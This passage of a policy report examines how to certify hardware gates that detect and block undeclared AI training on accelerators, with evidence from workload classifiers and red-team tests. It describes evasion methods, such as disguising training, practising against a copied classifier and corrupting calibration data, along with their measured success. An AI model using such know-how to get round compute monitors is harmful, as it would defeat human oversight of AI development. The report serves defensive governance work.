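Governments already phase out suspect products in stages. The Legal 500's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion And Removal To Civilian Agencies* (2026) describes a US order against Acronis, a maker of backup and security software. Agencies had to stop buying its products immediately and remove them within 180 days. They had 60 days to request exceptions, which required a compelling justification and a proposal for other safeguards, and the order encouraged closer monitoring until removal. This is a good outline for gates, except that the government signed the order on 31 July and did not publish the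 notice until 30 October, a month after the period for requesting exceptions had ended. Deadlines for chip owners should therefore run from the date of publication.

Replacing gates is also slower than uninstalling software. Replacing 100,000 gates in 180 days would require 56 technicians, each replacing ten a day. This assumes that the gate is a separate part and that replacements exist. If the flawed circuit is inside the accelerator, replacing the fleet at $30,000 per accelerator would cost $3 billion, and a corrected design might take years. The regulator should therefore set the final deadline only when it knows how soon replacements can arrive. NIST made a similar allowance when it told agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until FIPS 140-3 replacements became available.

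## Why learned systems do not fit a fixed evaluation target

Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 are written for a fixed product that does what its documents describe, and a learned component only partly fits that description. A laboratory can evaluate a patch because its author can point to the lines that changed. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, and retraining can change millions of parameters at once without anyone choosing the new values.

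### Where a learned component comes in

Most gates for AI compute need no AI of their own, so the established frameworks fit them about as well as they fit a bank card. LM-1, for example, checks signatures and counts clock cycles, and it rejects a forged licence in the same way whatever workload the accelerator is running.

Other gates would control access based on the type of work being run. A rule such as "no training without special permission" requires the gate to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model. Nobody can list everything that training might look like from outside, so developers usually train a classifier on examples. If the gate stops the accelerator whenever the classifier labels the work as training, the gate's main claim depends on the classifier's accuracy.

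A rule can also depend on how a model performed in a test. Suppose an accelerator may run only models that scored below 20% on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. The gate can be conventional, since it only has to compute the fingerprint of a model's weights and find a signed test result with the same fingerprint. A laboratory could certify that the gate allows only models with a signed passing result. It would be much harder to certify that the gate allows only models that can't help build weapons, because that also depends on how the models answer questions outside the test.

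### Evidence on workload classifiers

Ansari reports an earlier result of 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model architectures in cooperative settings. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against deliberate evasion, but several have appeared since.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They sampled these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, and trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to detect training. Over five rounds, they alternately devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. They assume that the owner cannot falsify the readings, so this classifier would itself need a certified root of trust.

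An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier had trouble with one of the four disguises they tested until they added a hand-written rule to detect when training updates the model's weights.

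*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the regular rhythm of training in the simulated power use of a whole data centre. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead trained a detector only on work the owner had declared, so that it would flag anything else. That experiment used one GPU and one small model.

| Signal | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
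|---|---|---|
| Readings from the GPU itself | 98.2% accuracy | As little as 43% detected |
| Current into one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Power of a simulated data centre | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows detected, but at least 87% of runs over a day |
| Current into one GPU, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of training windows detected | Also at least 99.9%, but no disguise adapted to the detector |

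### False alarms and disguises

Suppose 1% of 10,000 workloads are prohibited and a classifier mislabels 5% of both prohibited and permitted workloads. It flags 95 of the 100 prohibited workloads and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones, so 95 of 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of others. At those rates, with the same 1% prohibited, about 25% of alarms would be correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct with 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

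If only 16% of alarms are correct, an inspector who just has to ask the owner a few questions may be able to accept that rate. But a gate that stops the accelerator at every alarm would halt about five legitimate jobs for each prohibited one.

Continuous monitoring makes this worse. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single alarm and the GPU was idle for most of those hours. Even so, the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower before a gate could act on every alarm.

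All these averages hold only if prohibited jobs in the field resemble the ones in the test. An owner who wants to evade the rule will choose whichever disguise works best. For example, a classifier might catch 19 disguises 98% of the time and a twentieth 43% of the time. Its average would be 95%, but if every prohibited job used the twentieth disguise, it would miss 57 of 100, and the share of alarms that are correct would fall to 8%. The owner can also test disguises in advance. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, attackers who had a copy of the previous classifier evaded it up to 94% of the time.

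Watching for longer helps, but up to 13% of the disguised runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulated stayed hidden for a full day. If each of the day's 288 five-minute windows had given an independent 27% chance of detection, almost none would have stayed hidden, so some runs seem to be hard to detect all day long.

Disguising a training job makes it less efficient, however. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the strongest disguise needed 93–267% more computation to train a model equally well. A classifier that misses many disguised jobs may therefore still deter an owner who is short of chips from cheating.

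### Testing the assumptions

Learned systems come closest to meeting the assumption that the product has an exact version. A fingerprint identifies frozen weights down to the last bit, and attestation can show that a gate uses them. But the version also has to include the alarm threshold and the data used to set it. In one of Kimpson's tests, the threshold was set partly with recordings of an idle GPU, which were missing from the data that the detector learned from. The detector then missed all 188 hidden episodes of training and raised no alarm on permitted work. If someone calibrates a detector on the owner's chips after delivery, the laboratory has never seen the finished version.

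A fingerprint also does not show what the weights will do with new inputs. Kimpson used new recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled ordinary inference as training in every window where a language model was reading prompts. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed a hidden training run that the first had detected. Both classifiers were fixed and public, but an inspector could not have predicted these results by examining them.

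A complete functional specification is harder to provide for a learned system. LM-1's specification lists the five parts of a licence that must be correct. Patel points out that requirements are normally lists like this, which a tester can check one entry at a time, and finds it unclear what the requirement for a classifier should be. An error rate is the obvious candidate, but it is meaningful only for a stated set of workloads, and the owner is not obliged to stay within that set.

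Even "training" is hard to define. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training if it contains at least one complete update step. A job that computes every update and then discards it fits this definition, although it trains nothing. The detector flagged every window of such a job. Whether these flags are false alarms depends on what the rule is for.

Evaluators also expect to trace behaviour back to the design. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal by the inspection company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, argues that learned models are not black boxes, because anyone with access can follow every calculation. Its authors concede that the calculations interact in ways too complex for a person to understand as a whole. An evaluator can find the code in LM-1 that rejects a wrong device ID, whereas in a random forest they can follow each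 of the 500 votes without finding a tree that is responsible for recognising training. In one of Kimpson's classifiers, the procedure for setting the threshold gave zero, so a single vote out of 500 could trigger an alarm. Every step followed the design, but a small change in permitted work might have triggered a false alarm.

Testing every possible input at every interface is not feasible. LM-1's licence fields have only 32 combinations of right and wrong, but Kimpson's probe takes about a million readings in five seconds, each with 65,536 possible values. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 fragments.

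A laboratory can test a sample instead, but the error rate it measures applies only to workloads like those in the sample. Winter and colleagues explain that such estimates normally assume future data come from the same process as the test data. A hostile owner can deliberately break this assumption, and so can ordinary variation in workloads. In an exploratory check, Kimpson fitted detectors to a few minutes of normal work from one day. The detectors flagged 11% of the rest of the same recording and 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

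Known-answer self-tests are also less informative for learned systems. When Kimpson added a little training activity to the data used to set the detector's threshold, the detector missed one hidden run completely. It still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a self-test that used an obvious example would have passed.

The last assumption is that a search for vulnerabilities can be bounded. A laboratory can still attack a classifier for a fixed number of weeks, but the result is less durable. A flaw in LM-1's parser is gone once a developer fixes it, whereas in each of Rahman and Tajdari's rounds, new disguises at least partly defeated the latest classifier. After retraining, the classifier detected the disguises it had been trained on, but it was then a new version for the next round to attack.

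The attack-potential score also fits badly, because it has no factor for the slowdown from a disguise that halves training speed for as long as it is used. Such a disguise could score as Basic and still burden its user more than a much more sophisticated attack on a licence checker.

### Rules that age

A gate can meet its specification and still stop serving its purpose because the rule it enforces has gone out of date. LM-1's rule goes out of date slowly because a signature's validity doesn't depend on how people train models. Rules about workloads go out of date faster because they depend heavily on training methods.

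The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that this threshold is static while the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, frontier runs would grow about a thousandfold over a five-year certificate. Even if the gate counted every operation correctly, a limit initially set at the frontier would by the end also catch models trained with a thousandth of the frontier's computation. Better algorithms would also let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

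The signals that distinguish training can also disappear. Developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although people had thought that training needed more precise numbers than inference does. That difference would have given a gate an easy check, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers precision unlikely to be a reliable signal. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update step distinguishes training most clearly. Methods that change only a small fraction of a model's weights leave a shorter trace, so ordinary developers could make training harder to detect just by using these methods more.

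New chips are another source of change. Rahman and Tajdari found that classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. Classifiers trained on eight GPU models were at least 99% accurate on the ninth, but they may not be as accurate on a chip with a very different design.

Rules based on model evaluations also become outdated because users find better prompts and tools after a test result is signed. The same weights may later do things that the test did not reveal.

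Petrie and Aarne made updatable rules a design goal for flexHEG because AI technology and governance needs both change quickly. They roughly estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. A rule fixed at design time might be obsolete before most of the chips it was meant for were in use, but a new rule about workloads would need a new certificate.

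### The standards bodies

Patel lists AI components among the open problems of Common Criteria. An AI component's version changes whenever its weights do. People discover its typical failures, such as inputs designed to fool it, but can't specify them in advance. Patel notes early work on keeping the evidence for such systems current, but considers it an open question what to claim about them and how to check those claims.

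The bodies that maintain the standard are working on the problem. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) lists four relevant projects in a statement to the responsible ISO working group. ISO/IEC 26160 would extend Common Criteria and its evaluation manual to AI functionality. ISO/IEC 25959 concerns how to apply attack potential to deep learning. Of the two preliminary projects, one concerns the evaluation of AI-based technology and the other concerns the concept of a target of evaluation. The last project suggests that the working group thinks the problem goes beyond a few missing requirements. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the fifth edition of the standard's introductory part, came out two months after the statement.

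ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, presented a study in 2024 on whether AI certification was feasible. It proposed new functional and assurance requirements, protection profiles for EUCC, and evaluation standards specific to machine learning, among other things. It called the results encouraging but stressed that they did not amount to a full certification scheme. In a worked example about a medical tool, it named training and retraining as a challenge for certification.

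### Ordinary software has similar problems

Complex conventional software arguably does not fit a fixed target either. Patel's own account of uneven testing, shallow searches for weaknesses and drift after certification supports this. A cloud service that its vendor updates every day has no stable version to certify, so a frozen classifier is easier to certify in that respect. Certification already accepts some statistical claims, such as the false-alarm probability in a health test for random numbers.

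The data-centre detector of Kimpson and colleagues also supports this view. It follows a written algorithm with no learned component, yet the strongest disguise still hid training from it in most five-minute windows. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from inferring what an owner is doing from indirect signals, whatever method the gate uses.

The reply is right about versions and limited searches, but less convincing about specifications. If LM-1 accepts an expired licence, everyone can agree it has a bug, and the developer can correct the code and check that the rest still works. But a classifier with a claimed detection rate of 95% may not have broken any requirement when it misses a disguised job, and retraining it to catch that job can cause errors elsewhere. Kimpson compared two published classifiers, and only the one that Gargiulo and Kulp had retrained to resist disguises mistook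 all prompt reading for training.

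## Certifying a gate that relies on a learned component

If a classifier can miss a disguised job without breaking any requirement, nobody can certify that a gate containing it "prevents training". A controller can still ask for a narrower certificate, or change the rule so that the gate no longer needs a classifier. The six options below start with the one whose certificate has to establish the least. The example throughout is a gate that lets an accelerator run finished models but not train new ones. It has a sensor that measures the accelerator's activity, a classifier that labels it as training or inference, and a switch that pauses the accelerator.

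### Certify only the hardware

The target of evaluation can exclude the classifier and consist of the sensor, the switch and the connections between them. The claim is then that the accelerator runs only while the switch receives fresh, signed verdicts of "inference". This claim resembles LM-1's, with a verdict in place of a licence, so a laboratory could evaluate it at VAN.5 with existing methods.

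Classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's depend on this kind of hardware to keep the owner from falsifying the readings. A certificate for the hardware could stay valid when the developer retrains the classifier. Patel mentions certifying a small, stable core as one possible way to handle products that change constantly, though no certification scheme has a workable version yet.

The drawback is that the gate would still meet its security target if the classifier labelled everything as inference. Patel warns that developers can leave an evaluation with little to test by moving one function after another into the product's assumed environment. Here, moving classification alone is enough to do that. The security target should therefore state on its first page that the laboratory did not examine whether the classifier recognises training, and the controller should forbid vendors from advertising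 otherwise.

### Certify one frozen model

The target can also include one exact classifier, identified by its fingerprint, so the laboratory's results apply to the model the gate runs. The fingerprint has to cover the alarm threshold as well as the weights. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator might set a low threshold to catch more training, while a cloud provider might set a high one to avoid false alarms.

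Kimpson's detector needs calibration at each site, which is harder to handle because the owner may corrupt the recordings used for it. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold completely hid one disguised run.

After calibration, an inspector should run known training jobs to check that the detector flags them. This would have exposed the detector whose threshold came partly from unfamiliar recordings of an idle GPU, because it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while a working detector flagged all of it. But ordinary training would not have exposed the 90-second corruption, so the known jobs should include disguised ones.

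Freezing the model also lets the owner practise attacks on the same version until the next certificate. Secrecy would make this harder, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that a developer could keep the model secret from a state. Some agreements also require the mechanism to be open.

### Certify error rates

A laboratory can show that a classifier's error rate is probably below a limit, but not that the classifier never makes mistakes. The claim needs a limit, a population of inputs it covers, and a confidence level.

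If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If n trials produce no errors, the laboratory can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. To claim a limit of 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 trials with no errors, about 47,000 with one error, or about 63,000 with two.

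Common Criteria already accepts claims like this for the fingerprint and face recognition that unlocks phones. Its *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022) requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be within the claimed limit, not just the measured rate. In its worked example, a developer claims with 95% confidence that a fingerprint reader accepts the wrong person in at most 0.01% of transactions. Supporting that claim takes at least 30,000 impostor transactions without an error.

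The developer can test with 174 people instead of 30,000 by comparing each person's fingerprints with everyone else's stored ones, which gives 174 × 173 = 30,102 comparisons. The developer also claims, with 80% confidence, that the reader rejects the right person at most 5% of the time. To test this claim, each of the 174 people makes one genuine transaction, and at most five of these transactions may fail.

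The comparisons are not fully independent, since each person takes part in 346 of them, but Common Criteria accepts the resulting statistical loss. A similar shortcut would be riskier for a gate, because a developer could cut 42 hours of recordings from one accelerator into 30,000 five-second windows. If the accelerator was running the same model on similar prompts throughout, those windows would be closer to one trial than to 30,000. The laboratory should count separate jobs, drawn from a written list of chips, models and levels of demand.

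The evaluator of a fingerprint reader relies entirely on the developer's test report. Common Criteria justifies this by assuming that nobody uses the reader for security-sensitive services and that the phone limits failed attempts. Neither assumption holds for a gate whose owner can practise attacks without limit, so the laboratory should run its own trials on data that the developer has never seen. The rules for the report are still worth copying, because they require the developer to describe the test subjects and conditions and to report how many samples it excluded and why.

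According to Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security*, version 2.0 of the module came out in March 2025 and complies with the 2022 edition of the standard. ISO (2025) published general principles for evaluating the security of biometric systems, including their accuracy, detection of fakes and protection of privacy. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers two certification programmes, one for biometric components in login devices and one for checking faces remotely. It includes an optional test of whether accuracy differs between demographic groups. A gate needs a similar test across chip models, because a classifier can be accurate on average and still work badly on one model.

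Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 windows is far too high, because an accelerator produces 17,280 five-second windows a day and would have nearly two false alarms daily. A more useful limit is one false alarm per accelerator-year. Showing that a gate meets this limit takes three accelerator-years without a false alarm, or 11 days on 100 accelerators. Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work would correspond to about 1,000 a year.

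### What red teams can add

The 3/n bound holds only for inputs drawn from the stated population. In biometrics, for example, BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) defines the false match rate to count only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own finger or face without trying to imitate anyone. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often a burglar with a copy of the owner's fingerprint would be accepted.

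A bound on the classifier's average miss rate does not apply when an adaptive attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise training, and exactly one always gets past the classifier. A laboratory that tries 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of not trying that one. It can then correctly report that the average miss rate is below 1%. But an owner with a copy of the classifier can try all 1,000 and keep using the one that works.

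A red team, a group of specialists who attack the gate as an owner would, searches for a way to disguise training so that the classifier misses it. Any disguise that works is a known weakness in the gate. If the team finds none, this is evidence that such a disguise is hard to find, but it gives no error rate. The laboratory should therefore report the team's size, time, equipment and access to the classifier, along with its best disguise and how much that slowed training.

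Biometric evaluators test a fixed list of fakes, then search more freely for attacks that work. BIO-iTC, the international group responsible for the module, maintains a collection of fakes, such as printed vein patterns. When an evaluation covers fakes, the evaluator must test all those for the relevant body part, and the acceptance rate for each one must not exceed the claimed maximum. Because each rate is checked separately, a low average can't hide one fake that works. The evaluator then improves the most successful fakes and attacks again.

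A gate's profile could use this method but would need a longer search for attacks. Under Common Criteria, the attacks on fingerprint readers are expected to take no more than a week and to stay within Basic attack potential. The 2026 draft of the module has annexes for two higher levels of attack detection, and ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update* (2026) lists further work on the higher level for faces.

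Rahman and Tajdari's experiments suggest another test. They grouped disguises into 20 families, trained the classifier on all but one family, and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included attacks designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. For five of the 20 families, the best classifier detected less than 90%. A laboratory could similarly withhold some disguises from the developer and publish the worst result along with the average.

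### Approve retraining in advance

If every retrained classifier needs a new certificate, owners may find disguises faster than the laboratory can approve defences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical software that learns from data. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

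A plan for the training gate could allow new weights, and a new threshold within a stated range, but no changes to the sensor, the surrounding code or the rule. Each new version would have to:

- pass the error-rate tests on fresh data
- detect every disguise that earlier versions detected
- withstand a short red-team exercise
- correctly label ordinary inference on every supported chip

The last test guards against a new version that catches more disguises only because it also mistakes permitted work for training.

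The plan should also limit retries. If an inadequate classifier has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 such versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The laboratory should count every submission, including failures, and never reuse its secret test data.

The medical analogy fails in three ways. First, a hostile owner will look for a new disguise after every software update, which a tumour does not do, so passing last year's tests becomes weaker evidence over time. Second, medical errors are often discovered because a patient whose tumour the software missed may return with symptoms, but an owner who successfully hides a training job will not report it. Third, owners have a reason to corrupt the data used for retraining, and patients do not. The plan should therefore exclude recordings from owners' sites unless an inspector supervised them.

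### Certify the process and monitor the gate

A certificate could instead cover how the developer builds, tests and releases classifiers. Patel considers certifying the process that produces software and examining only samples of the result, but again finds no workable scheme.

Several recent AI standards concern processes. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. A certificate for such a system means an organisation has suitable procedures for managing its AI, not that any particular classifier works. In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, covering every stage from design to disposal. These include steps developers should take against threats such as tampered training data, but they are not a certification scheme.

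The proposal by Winter and colleagues is closer to a product certificate, because its audit covers the application's functional requirements and data quality as well as its development. In 2021, however, they restricted it to low-risk uses of supervised learning, which would not include a gate that can stop a data centre or enforce a treaty.

Process certification suits a classifier that changes every month, but it relies on monitoring to catch bad versions. Owners' complaints will reveal false alarms but not missed training, so the controller can look for misses by planting disguised training jobs on randomly chosen accelerators. If the gate detects all 300 planted jobs, the miss rate for disguises of those kinds is probably below 1%. The certificate should state in advance how many misses would suspend it.

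Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping old usage logs and rechecking them whenever a better classifier becomes available. An owner could then never be sure that a past disguise would stay hidden, though this would not deter one who no longer cared about discovery.

### Replace classification with declared computations

Petrie and Aarne also propose having the owner declare what a job computes, so that the gate no longer has to guess. The procedure works roughly as follows:

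1. The owner declares the job's operations, such as matrix multiplications and data transfers, and the data that each one uses.
2. The guarantee processor checks that these operations obey a written rule.
3. As the job runs, the guarantee processor recomputes random portions of the results to confirm that the accelerator is doing what the owner declared.
4. Authenticated encryption between accelerators prevents undeclared data from entering the job.

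For the training gate, the rule might be that a job may use only registered weights, may not change them, and may not carry other data from one request to the next. This rule would catch both ordinary training and methods that store small changes separately from the main weights. A laboratory could test it with declarations that each break one part of the rule, much as it would test LM-1 with faulty licences. A related idea is to monitor the accelerator's memory for changes to the weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates as moderately feasible, within three years.

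Writing the rule is still difficult. Companies that run models often save intermediate results between requests to avoid repeating work. A strict rule would forbid this, but an exception might give owners somewhere to hide training. An owner could also send training results out as "answers" and register them later as a new model, so the rule would need to limit the size of answers and who may register weights.

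Some jobs cannot be fully declared in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the input determines which parts of the model process it. The owner can instead declare each operation as it happens, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would produce about 10 kilobytes of data a second per accelerator, or one gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000. They suggest keeping compact running totals where possible. Another of their options is to make the accelerator available only through software that has no functions for forbidden work. This is easier to check but forces developers to change how they work.

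The certificate has to cover more under this option than under any other. The laboratory has to evaluate the guarantee processor, its access to the accelerator's data, and the language of the declarations. It also has to confirm that the accelerator cannot run anything undeclared. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates 20 ways to govern inference, rates attestation that inference ran in a trusted execution environment as possible in the near term. It rates cryptographic proof that a stated computation produced a given output as still requiring research and development.

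Declared computations may also remain useful as the distinction between training and inference becomes less reliable. Ansari expects this to happen as models use more computation while answering and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A rule that limits the total computation behind a result would still work, because it does not depend on whether the job is labeled training or inference.

### A claim for the training gate

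| Option | What a laboratory could certify | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | The accelerator pauses without a fresh verdict of "inference" | The verdict may be wrong |
| Frozen model | The gate runs one exact classifier and threshold | The owner can practise against it |
| Error rates | Mistakes are rare on listed workloads and disguises | Other disguises may work |
| Approved retraining | Every new version has passed the agreed tests | The tests may lag behind the owners |
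| Process and monitoring | The developer follows sound procedures | No claim about a particular version |
| Declared computations | Every job matches its declaration and obeys the rule | The hardware does not exist yet |

Until hardware for declared computations exists, the best certificate would combine the first four options. The hardware claim makes the readings trustworthy, the fingerprint fixes what the laboratory tested, the error rates tell owners and inspectors what to expect, and approved retraining keeps the classifier current. With illustrative figures, the claim might read:

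> When the gate uses the classifier and threshold identified by the listed fingerprint, it pauses the accelerator within one minute of an alarm, and an owner with High attack potential cannot alter the readings, the classifier or the pause. On the listed inference workloads, it raises at most one false alarm per accelerator-year, with 95% confidence. In each of the 20 listed families of disguise, it raises an alarm within an hour on at least 95% of training runs, with 95% confidence for each family. Four specialists with a copy of the classifier spent 12 weeks looking for other disguises and found none that let a training run continue for a day at more than a fifth of normal speed without an alarm.

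To support the detection rate, the laboratory needs 59 runs without a miss for each family. If the 95% confidence has to apply to all 20 families at once, it needs 117 such runs for each, or 2,340 in total. At up to an hour each, the 2,340 runs add less than a tenth to the three accelerator-years of testing for false alarms. At $2 per accelerator-hour, all the testing would cost about $57,000, far less than the likely cost of four specialists' work for 12 weeks.

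No published detector appears to meet this claim. The false-alarm limit is about a thousand times lower than the rate in Kimpson's test. The red-team condition would also be hard to meet, because the strongest disguise against the data-centre power detector kept 27–52% of normal training efficiency, and some simulated runs stayed hidden for a full day. For now, a controller could certify the hardware alone and use the classifier's alarms to decide which sites to inspect first.
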